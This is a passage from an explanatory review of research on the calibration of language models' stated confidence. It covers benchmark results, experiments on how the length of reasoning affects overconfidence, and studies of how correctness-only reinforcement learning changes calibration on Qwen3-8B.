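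Not all new results come with a calibration error. The November leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error. In October 2026, Scale Labs' overview page gave only accuracy for the exam's newer Diamond version, including 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Part of the measured overconfidence comes from faults in the exam. If the answer key is wrong, a right answer given with 95% confidence counts as a confident mistake. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with about 15% of the public answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed questions and scored the models again. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 and Grok 4.1's from 83 to 47. On the whole set, they fell from 45 to 36 and from 73 to 63. The corrections also raised accuracy, so the lower errors do not mean that the models judged their own answers any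 better.

Phan and colleagues interpret high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model that is always wrong has a calibration error of 0 if it always states 0% confidence. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has an error of 100. The objection is correct, but the models on the leaderboard resemble neither case, because they answer wrongly with high confidence.

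### Models that search the web

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that are very hard to answer without a web browser. A question in its style asks for the title of a 1995 film and identifies its lead actress only by her marriage to a footballer who scored in a World Cup final. Models must state their confidence in each answer. OpenAI published the first results in 2025, and Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a public reimplementation, reports them alongside its own.

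| Model | OpenAI: accuracy | OpenAI: error | Inspect Evals: accuracy | Inspect Evals: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 69 | 0.9% | 56 |
| GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | 82 | 2.5% | 80 |
| o1 | 9.9% | 65 | 10% | 48 |

According to Inspect Evals, OpenAI did not give the formula for its calibration error, so the reimplementation uses ECE. The reimplementation's errors are lower than OpenAI's in all three rows. This would be expected if OpenAI had used an RMS error, but it does not prove that it did, because Inspect Evals ran GPT-4o with browsing on only 276 questions and o1 on only 100.

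When hardly any answers are right, ECE nearly equals mean confidence. In the Inspect Evals runs, GPT-4o's mean stated confidence was therefore about 56% without browsing and about 80% with it, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points. One possible reason is that a search usually finds pages that match some of the clues, and the model takes a partial match as confirmation. The two runs covered different numbers of questions, but the original results also show higher calibration error with browsing.

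Accuracy on BrowseComp has since risen considerably. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic's system card, and 91.2% for Kimi K3. A model with this accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE of only about 0.09, so AUROC would be more informative.

### A ranking by Brier score

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored fifteen models and one person by Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest (best) Brier score among the models, at 0.103. The person got only 70.5% right and still scored 0.105, level with the best models. Higher accuracy normally improves the Brier score, so Opus 4.6 must have judged its own answers considerably better than Gemini did. This fits the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 4.6 had the lower calibration error despite being 12 points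 less accurate, and Dai and Wang's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on most questions.

Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the Brier score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875). The largest source of error was underconfidence on questions designed to be unknowable, where models stated 25% even when they were right far more often than that. A single calibration figure therefore depends on how many such questions a benchmark contains.

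### Why these figures do not isolate reinforcement learning

o1-preview differs from GPT-4o in more than its reinforcement learning. It also thinks at length before answering, and OpenAI may have trained it differently on when to decline. The SimpleQA results give some reason to suspect the last of these, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, declined almost four times as often as o1-preview.

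Some reasoning models also differ more from each other in calibration than from chat models. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were about equally accurate (7.8% and 8.5%), but their calibration errors were 84 and 73. GPT-4o's error was 88, only 4 points above o1's. Both reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so that training alone cannot explain the difference between them. The exam's question filter may explain part of it, since the filter used o1 but not R1. However, it did not use Grok 2 either, and Grok 2's error was 89.

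The gains from 2025 to 2026 are also hard to attribute to one cause. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI may have changed the model's size, training data, reinforcement learning and length of thinking, and any of these could have lowered the error.

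## Experiments on longer thinking

To measure thinking's effect more directly, researchers can keep the model fixed and vary the length or content of its thinking trace before it states a confidence. Some of these experiments found that longer thinking improves calibration, and others found that it makes models more overconfident.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether accuracy or confidence rises faster. When a model is overconfident throughout, its expected calibration error (ECE) is its mean stated confidence $\bar{c}$ minus its accuracy, so a change in the thinking changes the ECE by

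$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\bar{c} - \Delta\text{acc}$$

If longer thinking adds 10 points to accuracy and 5 to confidence, the ECE falls by 0.05. If it adds 2 points to accuracy and 8 to confidence, the ECE rises by 0.06.

### Cutting traces short

Yoon and colleagues stopped each model's reasoning after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its tokens, and had the model give its answer and confidence at each point. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, because stopping early changes accuracy relatively little on them.

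On NonambigQA, the reasoning models' Brier score improved steadily along the trace, while the chat models' score was best before any reasoning and worse at the end. The researchers fitted a straight line to each measure to summarize the trend. The table shows the slopes on TriviaQA.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.000 | +0.004 | +0.002 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.003 | −0.007 | +0.008 |
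| GLM-4 (chat) | +0.007 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| GLM-Z1 | +0.009 | −0.016 | +0.026 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (chat) | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| EXAONE-Deep | +0.006 | −0.016 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | +0.003 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3, thinking on | +0.004 | −0.005 | +0.005 |

The slopes seem to be per step of 10%, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's ECE fell from 0.150 with no thinking to 0.063 at the end of its ordinary trace, or about 0.009 per step. If so, GLM-Z1's ECE fell by about 0.16 over the whole trace while its accuracy rose by about 9 points, so more than half of its improvement in calibration may come from better answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose by only about 3 points while its ECE fell by 0.07, so most of its improvement came from lower confidence. Qwen3's ECE fell by little more than its accuracy rose, and the ECE trend was not statistically significant.

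The gains in AUROC are better evidence that reasoning gives the models information about their own answers. AUROC improved clearly only for the reasoning models. In the trace about the Athenian council, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the same correct answer wherever the trace was cut off, but its confidence dipped in the part about Pericles.

These results describe how confidence develops along a trace that the model would have continued if it had not been cut. They do not show what would happen if the model had a small thinking budget from the start, because it might then write a shorter trace and reach a conclusion sooner. The last cut is where the model stopped on its own, so the experiment has no data on thinking beyond that point.

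### Removing backtracking and alternatives

To find out which parts of the trace matter, Yoon and colleagues edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked the model for a new answer and confidence. In one test, they used GPT-4.1 to delete the passages in which the model explored alternatives, revised its reasoning or backtracked, leaving only what directly supported the final answer. They checked 100 edited traces by hand and judged that more than 90% met their criteria.

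| Trace | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No backtracking or alternatives | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No thinking | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

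The edited traces also lacked the passage where the researchers forced the model to assess its confidence, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Even compared with that row, removing backtracking and alternatives raised the ECE by about 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.15 on NonambigQA. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model must have become more confident. Its mean confidence on NonambigQA was at most 69% with the complete trace and could be as high as 84% with the edited one.

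The edited trace gave as bad an ECE as no thinking but a better AUROC, so even one-sided reasoning contained some information about which answers were right.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and refining earlier steps matter most for calibration, but their experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion. GPT-4.1 had the final answer when it edited the traces, and it removed the passages that did not support that answer. The model then received an argument for one answer with no evidence against it, and high confidence is a reasonable response to such an argument. The experiment shows that the model uses contrary evidence in its trace when it states a confidence, but it does not separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of searching for it.

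### Teaching chat models to think slowly

If slow thinking improves calibration, it should also do so in models that were not trained to think slowly. Yoon and colleagues gave three chat models prompts containing three reasoning traces as examples to follow. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written the traces for other TriviaQA questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | NonambigQA: ECE before | ECE after |
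|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.714 | 0.784 | 0.309 | 0.269 |
| GLM-4 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.631 | 0.796 | 0.338 | 0.126 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.712 | 0.798 | 0.326 | 0.279 |

Calibration improved on every measure, and the gains did not depend on more accurate answers, since accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points for EXAONE on both sets and for Qwen2.5 on NonambigQA.

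GLM-4's large gain partly reflects a poor starting point. Without the examples, its ECE in this experiment was 0.150 on TriviaQA and 0.338 on NonambigQA, compared with 0.084 and 0.246 in the main comparison. With the examples, its ECE fell below even the main-comparison figures. The examples may also have shown the chat models a lower or more varied range of confidence to imitate, but uniformly lowering confidence could not have raised AUROC.

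Yoon and colleagues also made reasoning models think for longer than they otherwise would. They appended "Wait," to the end of a trace so that the model resumed its reasoning, and repeated this over several rounds. The extra thinking did not reliably improve calibration further. The researchers suggest that the quality of slow thinking matters more than its quantity. On a factual question, a model that has already weighed the alternatives it can recall may have little new evidence to consider.

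### Higher reasoning effort

Commercial models offer a more practical way to vary the amount of thinking, because users can choose a reasoning effort or a token budget in advance. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. For Claude, they estimated the number of thinking tokens for each level and set it as the budget. The models answered questions from five sets and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

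The abstract concludes that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but the average results across the two models were better accuracy and better calibration. The results differ by question set:

- On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps, neither changed much.
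- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more.

If the GPQA figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence on GPQA rose by about 5 points. Higher effort therefore seems to have raised confidence on both GPQA and SimpleQA, but accuracy rose more than confidence only on GPQA.

Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, accuracy is zero, so the ECE equals the mean stated confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning reinforced the models' mistaken line of thought.

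This is direct evidence that effort can raise confidence in a wrong answer, but choosing questions by outcome limits what we can conclude about overall calibration. The selection leaves out both the mistakes that higher effort corrected and the right answers, on which a rise in confidence would be an improvement. The study reports ECE but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones.

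The models' results across the five question sets also suggest that they adjust their confidence too little to question difficulty. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.69 for Claude, about −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and close to −1 for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It would be exactly −1 for an overconfident model that stated the same confidence on every set, or that lowered its confidence on harder sets by a fixed fraction of the fall in accuracy, such as 5 points for every 10. These estimates are rough because there are only five sets per model, but they fit the finding that Claude's confidence in persistent mistakes rose least when effort increased.

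### A second look at the trace

Mei and colleagues then tested whether more thinking helps when the model thinks about its confidence instead of the question. In a new session, they gave a model the reasoning and answer from its first attempt and asked how confident it was that the answer was right, without letting it change the answer. They compared a neutral prompt, one that asked the model to identify flaws in the reasoning, and one that asked for flaws but hid the confidence stated in the first attempt.

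The neutral prompt slightly raised the average ECE. Both prompts that asked for flaws lowered it, most clearly on SimpleQA, although hiding the first confidence slightly raised the ECE on StrategyQA. On a SimpleQA question about when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra, the model first guessed 1961 with 75% confidence, but the right answer was 1969. When asked for flaws, it identified its reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

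The average combines opposite results for different models. Second looks improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened Claude's, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

The responses to one GPQA chemistry question illustrate the difference. All three models chose a wrong option, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with 95% confidence and Claude with 90%. Claude then approved its reasoning under all three prompts and raised its confidence to 95% each time. o3-mini stayed at 95% under the neutral prompt and dropped to 75% and 80% under the two prompts that asked for flaws. It objected that the reasoning lacked detail about the reaction mechanism but still considered the wrong option plausible.

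A prompt that asks for flaws may lower confidence without helping the model find its mistakes. On SimpleQA, where all the models got under 40% right, lowering confidence on all answers would improve ECE by itself. On an easier set such as StrategyQA, doing the same could make the models underconfident, which may be why the most critical prompt raised ECE there. Only a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, could show whether the second look helped the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

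### Judging the confidence of experts

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is often relevant to this debate because of its title, but its task differs from the others. Models had to assess how confident experts are in statements about climate from the ClimateX dataset, which the paper extended to human and planetary health.

The recent reasoning models made the correct judgment for 48.7% of statements, compared with 89.3% for models that could search for evidence. Increasing the reasoning budget consistently worsened calibration and made the models more overconfident.

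In the other experiments, a model states the chance that its own answer is right. In this one, it predicts how confident experts are in a statement. If experts have medium confidence and the model answers "high", it counts as overconfident, even though it may be quite unsure that "high" is correct. The task doesn't measure that uncertainty, so a model could do badly on it and still state well-calibrated confidence in its own answers, or the reverse.

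The possible cause is similar to the problem with SimpleQA. Experts base their confidence on the published evidence, and a model that cannot recall that evidence cannot reconstruct it by thinking longer. It may instead produce more arguments for a statement that already sounds plausible. Lacombe and colleagues similarly suggest that access to information limits performance on such tasks more than depth of reasoning does. Search may have an extra advantage here if it finds the experts' published judgment.

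### The lock-in explanation

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a theory of why longer thinking could cause overconfidence. They propose that a model commits early to a first hypothesis $h_0$. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the model tends to write sentences that agree with $h_0$ and seldom contradicts it. Its stated confidence depends on how consistent the whole text is, so confidence grows with length. Whether the answer is right depends only on whether $h_0$ was right:

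$$\text{acc}(B) = P(h_0 \text{ is right}) \;\text{ for every budget } B, \qquad \bar{c}(B)\ \text{never falls as } B \text{ grows}$$

In practice, the researchers expect brief reasoning to correct superficial errors before this process dominates, so ECE would fall up to some thinking budget $B^*$ and then rise. Suppose a model has 40% accuracy and 70% confidence with no thinking, 60% and 75% after 500 tokens, and 60% and 90% after 2,000 tokens. The gap between confidence and accuracy goes from 30 points to 15 and back to 30, so $B^*$ is about 500 tokens.

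Hiremath and Hiremath wrote 47 trap questions with plausible wrong answers. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slips back 2 metres each night. It reaches the top on day 8, but a hasty calculation gives 10. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, with four prompts, which ranged from telling it to answer directly to telling it to work through several approaches and check them. In a follow-up prompt, they asked for its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

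| Prompt | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Confidence minus accuracy | Mean confidence (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46.1% | 0.044 | 0.493 | 95% |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 0.104 | 0.249 | 98% |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 0.050 | 0.336 | 99% |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 0.015 | 0.245 | 98% |

The reported ECE is worst with brief reasoning and best with the longest, which does not match the predicted U shape. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and call the pattern partial support, since the ECE does not fall steadily.

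The reported ECE values cannot be correct if they describe the same answers as the other columns, because ECE can never be smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy. In every row it is smaller, by a factor of more than ten in the first and last. Averaging over the experiment's three runs cannot explain this. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is the safer measure. It was largest with no reasoning and about half as large with the most reasoning, as accuracy rose by 28 points and mean confidence by only about 3, from 95%.

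The rise in accuracy also contradicts a strict version of the theory, in which the first hypothesis decides the answer at every budget. Hiremath and Hiremath concede that real models can revise that hypothesis. The step-by-step prompt did worse than the brief one, as an account of drift would predict, but the researchers estimate only 40 to 50 usable answers per level, so the difference could be chance. Only 42% of responses were usable, and models may have been more likely to give unusable ones when uncertain. The researchers tested a larger Llama model only without reasoning.

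The lock-in theory fits the edited traces from Yoon and colleagues better than it fits the data presented with it. A trace with every alternative edited out is what a locked-in model would write. These traces left the ECE about as high as with no thinking, and the model was up to 89% confident at 73% accuracy. The complete traces did not have this effect because they contained doubts and other candidate answers. Lock-in may therefore describe some reasoning, especially short reasoning by chat models, without being a general result of longer thinking.

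Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a stopping rule, CABStop, which they did not test. At intervals, it compares the stated confidence with a separate estimate of accuracy, such as the agreement among five sampled continuations, and stops the reasoning when confidence is more than 0.10 higher. If all five samples repeat the same mistake, their agreement is high and the rule does not stop the reasoning. When it does stop, it returns the current confidence, which is already more than 0.10 above the estimated accuracy.

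### Confidence before and after thinking

Stating a confidence both before and after the same trace shows what the thinking changed. The two numbers answer different questions. Before thinking, the model can only estimate how often it solves a question like this one. Afterwards, it can also use the trace $z$ and the answer $\hat{y}$ that it produced. For a question $x$, the two probabilities are linked:

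$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,P(\text{right} \mid x, z, \hat{y})\,\big|\,x\,\bigr] = P(\text{right} \mid x)$$

If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, a perfect estimate before thinking is 60%. After thinking, the estimate might be 80% on half of the attempts and 40% on the other half, but the average must still be 60%. Thinking should therefore raise confidence on good attempts and lower it on bad ones, without raising the average. A model whose average confidence rises after thinking was miscalibrated before it, after it, or both.

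In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to state both confidence estimates. Their reward compares the first estimate with the share of sampled attempts at the question that were right, and the second with whether the specific answer given was right. On question sets unlike the mathematics problems used in training, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 4.97 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.61 points when it was wrong.

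These changes go in the right direction and contradict the idea that reasoning necessarily strengthens confidence in a wrong answer. But they are small, as thinking widened the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers by under 9 points. The model had also received rewards for accurate confidence, so its behaviour is weak evidence about models trained without such rewards.

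The same study compares models that learned to state one confidence, either before or after thinking, with the same target for that confidence. (The target was the share of attempts that were right.)

| Questions | Model size | Before: ECE | Before: AUROC | After: ECE | After: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 7B | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.079 | 0.793 |
| BigMathDigits | 30B | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
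| GPQA | 7B | 0.387 | 0.553 | 0.218 | 0.622 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.190 | 0.571 | 0.090 | 0.733 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.130 | 0.606 | 0.121 | 0.840 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.183 | 0.495 | 0.183 | 0.868 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.661 | 0.557 | 0.464 | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.756 | 0.487 | 0.492 | 0.683 |

Confidence stated after thinking had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons. On the mathematics problems, which resemble the training data, confidence stated before thinking had a slightly lower ECE, but the 30-billion-parameter model achieved this by stating nearly the same number every time.

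The table probably overstates how much thinking helps. Finlay and colleagues found that confidence stated before thinking is hard to train, because all attempts at a question share one target and the reward varies little between them. The stated confidence then collapses to a few values. In the full method, they avoided this by training the first confidence alone for 400 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger. The poor AUROC in the "before" columns may come partly from this training problem and not from a lack of information before thinking.

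Stating a first estimate also seems to improve the final one. The full method had a lower ECE than a model that stated only a final confidence and had the same reward for it. This held on all four sets at both sizes, for example 0.082 against 0.161 on TriviaQA for the smaller model. Its AUROC was higher in only five of the eight comparisons. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first estimate captures the difficulty of the question, which leaves the second to assess the particular answer. They did not test this explanation directly, and the two training schedules also differed. The choice of target matters, since swapping the two targets worsened the ECE on all three unfamiliar sets at both sizes.

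### Why long traces go with low confidence

Zeng and colleagues gave every model the same limit of 32,000 tokens and let it decide how many to use. Within one set of questions, they found that models state higher confidence when their reasoning is shorter, and on science questions longer traces also went with lower accuracy. This can look like the opposite of what happened when Mei and colleagues raised the effort, because models tend to use more tokens on questions they find hard. It does not mean that a larger budget lowers confidence or accuracy.

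Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on each easy question, gets 90% of them right and states 90% confidence. On each hard question it writes 8,000 tokens, and it gets 30% of them right and states 60% confidence. Suppose also that doubling the length of every trace raises accuracy to 92% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, and confidence to 92% and 75%. The extra thinking then raises accuracy and confidence on both kinds of question, but longer traces still go with lower accuracy and confidence because the model writes more on hard questions.

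Repeating the same question several times would remove the differences in difficulty, but the length of an attempt would still be a result of its success or failure, not the cause. An attempt that finds a convincing solution early will stop early, while one that goes wrong may continue for thousands of tokens. To measure the effect of a budget, researchers have to set the budget themselves and compare the same questions at each level.

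The length of a trace is still a useful sign of a question's difficulty when the model chooses how long to think. Setting a higher effort in advance probably weakens this sign, because it also lengthens traces for questions the model had already solved.

### Where the results fit together and where they conflict

The results on science questions are compatible, because longer thinking can make models more confident and still improve their calibration by correcting many answers. This benefit should shrink as accuracy levels off, and a model whose confidence kept rising after that would become worse calibrated. The improvement along traces is also compatible with the lack of improvement after "Wait," because the first concerns thinking before a model stops on its own and the second concerns thinking past that point.

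Results on factual questions conflict. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B became less confident and better calibrated along its trace on TriviaQA, but o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken together, became worse calibrated with more effort on SimpleQA. One likely reason is how much the models can recall about the questions. A model that recalls relevant facts can use them to check its answer, while one that recalls little may generate false supporting details and treat them as evidence. NonambigQA casts some doubt on this explanation, because the distilled model's calibration still improved along the trace even though it answered only about half of the questions correctly. However, its accuracy on SimpleQA is far lower than that.

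The experiments also use different models, ways of stating confidence and interventions. Yoon and colleagues compared unfinished traces with finished ones, while Mei and colleagues compared finished traces at different levels of effort. Running one model on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with the same confidence prompt and fixed budgets, would show whether the questions explain the different results. That experiment would need to measure AUROC and mean confidence as well as ECE, because the same fall in ECE can come from better answers, more caution on every answer or better recognition of mistakes.

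Claude's result is harder to explain. Claude, the best-calibrated of the four models on average, became more overconfident when asked to examine its own reasoning, while two less well-calibrated models improved. Mei and colleagues suggest that undisclosed details of Claude's implementation may be responsible. Good initial calibration might explain a smaller improvement, since it leaves less to correct, but not the rise in overconfidence.

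## What training on correctness alone does to confidence

Correctness-only RL gives a response the same reward whatever confidence the model states in it, so the reward does nothing to discourage high stated confidence in a wrong answer. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that calibration needs separate training. That conclusion is sound, but it does not follow that correctness-only RL must make a model more overconfident. Experiments that measure the same model before and after such training give only limited support for that claim.

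### What the reward argument implies

When the confidence comes after the answer, GRPO's updates do not, on average, favor one number over another. To see why, let $x$ be the question, $r$ the thinking trace, $a$ the answer, $c$ the stated confidence and $A$ the response's advantage. Once $x$, $r$ and $a$ are fixed, $A$ does not depend on $c$, so the average push on the stated confidence is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,r,a)\,\big|\,x,r,a\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[A \mid x,r,a]\;\nabla_\theta \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x,r,a) = 0$$

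The sum on the right is the total probability of all the confidences the model could write. It is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues analyze rewards that combine correctness with confidence and also find that the correctness part contributes nothing to this gradient on average.

Training can still change calibration. Answering more questions correctly lowers an overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE), and a different reasoning trace may lead the model to state a different confidence. The equation covers neither effect because it holds the trace fixed.

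Chance can also move the confidence. The push is zero on average, but not in any single update. If "0.95" happens to accompany most of the right answers in one batch, it becomes more probable. These changes can accumulate over thousands of updates, and the reward does not reverse them. If this argument is right, two training runs could end with similar accuracy and quite different confidence.

### One model before and after training on mathematics and code

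In two papers from September 2026, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and measured its stated confidence before and after. Fan and colleagues used GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. They trained the model separately on 9,500 mathematics problems and 9,500 coding problems, with three random seeds for each. They used seven mathematics test sets, including three years of AIME, and four coding test sets. In each response, the model solved the problem, wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its solution, and stated its confidence as a decimal.

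The table gives averages over the test sets and seeds. As before, accuracy plus ECE is the upper limit on mean stated confidence.

| Tested on | Correctness-only RL | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 43.9% | 0.472 | 91.1% | 0.644 |
| Mathematics | On mathematics | 70.6% | 0.199 | 90.5% | 0.775 |
| Mathematics | On code | 56.4% | 0.335 | 89.9% | 0.734 |
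| Code | None | 45.5% | 0.418 | 87.3% | 0.690 |
| Code | On code | 58.1% | 0.182 | 76.3% | 0.753 |
| Code | On mathematics | 49.5% | 0.315 | 81.0% | 0.721 |

On mathematics, accuracy rose by 26.7 points and ECE fell by 0.273. The starting model's stated confidence was probably close to its limit of 91%, since it failed on more than half of the problems. ECE would therefore have fallen by about this much if the model had kept stating 91% and only its accuracy had improved. Training on code had a similar effect on the mathematics tests, where accuracy rose by 12.5 points and ECE fell by 0.137.

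Although the average held steady, the upper limit on mean confidence rose by 1 to 3 points on the four easier mathematics sets and fell by 2 to 4 on the three AIME sets. The gap between the highest and lowest limits grew from 5 points to 12, so the trained model probably adjusted its confidence to difficulty a little better. It was still very overconfident on AIME, where its mean confidence could be as high as 86% although it got only 51% of the answers right.

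The trained model also ranked its answers better. Its AUROC on mathematics rose by 0.131, though some of this gain may come from better answers rather than better judgment. Fan and colleagues also computed confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible digit, instead of using the number it wrote. This method gave a higher AUROC both before and after training (0.765 and 0.864), but a somewhat smaller gain.

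On code, ECE fell by almost twice as much as accuracy rose, so better answers cannot fully explain the drop. The model must also have stated lower confidence, by about 11 points if it was overconfident throughout before training, even though the reward did not depend on confidence. ECE also varied much more than accuracy across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.070 around a mean of 0.182, compared with a standard deviation of 0.007 for accuracy. In runs that rewarded accurate confidence, the standard deviation of ECE on code was 0.024 or less. The reward argument predicts this difference, because without a reward for confidence nothing holds it at a particular level.

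The improvement on code was also uneven. On HumanEval+, an easier set where the starting model already got 83% right, average ECE was 0.105 before training and 0.113 after, with a standard deviation of 0.098 between runs.

Confidence did not fall in every model. When Fan and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 46.0% and ECE fell from 0.531 to 0.391. The highest mean confidence consistent with these figures therefore rose from 80% to 85%. The smaller model probably became more confident, but its accuracy rose more than its confidence did. This comparison used one seed.

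Fan and colleagues describe models trained on correctness alone as systematically overconfident. Their results support this for the trained model, but the same model was more overconfident before training, on both mathematics and code.

### Higher confidence on general questions

Wang and colleagues started from the same model and drew on the same collection of mathematics problems, but their model's confidence rose with training. They tested it on eight mathematics sets and eight others: six of factual questions, one of reading comprehension, and one of puzzles (LiveBench's reasoning set).

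| Questions | Correctness-only RL | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before | 59.3% | 0.344 | 93.7% | 0.719 |
| Mathematics | After | 64.2% | 0.315 | 95.7% | 0.732 |
| General | Before | 45.4% | 0.469 | 92.3% | 0.657 |
| General | After | 43.9% | 0.515 | 95.4% | 0.642 |
| General, without LiveBench | Before | 44.3% | 0.478 | 92.1% | 0.663 |
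| General, without LiveBench | After | 46.0% | 0.497 | 95.6% | 0.647 |

On mathematics, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose, so confidence probably went up by about 2 points. On the general questions ECE rose, and about two-thirds of that rise comes from LiveBench, where the model's accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 29.3%. The paper's five methods that reward confidence also ended between 26% and 33% when they started from the same model, so the drop does not seem to be an accident of one run. Wang and colleagues do not explain it. LiveBench has its own rule-based graders, so the cause may be that the training changed how the model formats its answers.

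With LiveBench excluded, accuracy on general questions rose slightly, but ECE still rose by about 0.02. The model was therefore stating higher confidence, by about 3 points if it was overconfident throughout. The effect is clearest on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where accuracy stayed at about 21% while ECE rose from 0.641 to 0.720. This raises the upper limit on mean confidence from 85% to 93%. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed at 55% and ECE rose from 0.369 to 0.414. Training on mathematics problems gave the model hardly any new facts to recall, so its higher confidence increased the calibration error.

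This is the best evidence among these runs that correctness-only RL can worsen stated confidence, but it comes from a single training run. Wang and colleagues did repeat two of the methods that reward confidence, and the Brier score of one of them on general questions had a standard deviation of less than 0.01, compared with a rise of 0.051 after correctness-only RL. But the coding results of Fan and colleagues show that stability in runs that reward confidence is weak evidence of stability in runs that do not.

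### Why the starting accuracies differ

The same Qwen3-8B got 43.9% on mathematics in one paper and 59.3% in the other. Different test sets cannot explain the gap, because it is just as large on the four sets that both papers used.

| Test set | Before RL: Fan et al. | Before RL: Wang et al. | After RL: Fan et al. | After RL: Wang et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.1% | 84.5% | 93.9% | 89.5% |
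| AIME 2024 | 24.0% | 48.2% | 61.0% | 52.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 17.2% | 35.0% | 45.1% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 13.6% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.2% |

The starting models were about equally good on the easier problems of MATH-500 but far apart on AIME. The prompts are the most likely reason. Wang and colleagues told the model to think first, inside a marked thinking block, and then give a short answer and a confidence. Fan and colleagues asked for a step-by-step solution and did not mention a thinking block, so their starting model may have answered without the long reasoning that helps most on hard problems. Both papers capped mathematics responses at 8,192 tokens during training, so the cap is not an obvious cause.

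If the prompt is the reason, part of the 27-point gain in accuracy came from getting the model to use an ability it already had. After training, the two models were about equally good on AIME. Some of the fall in ECE would also come from the model using that existing ability, and a different prompt might have produced it.

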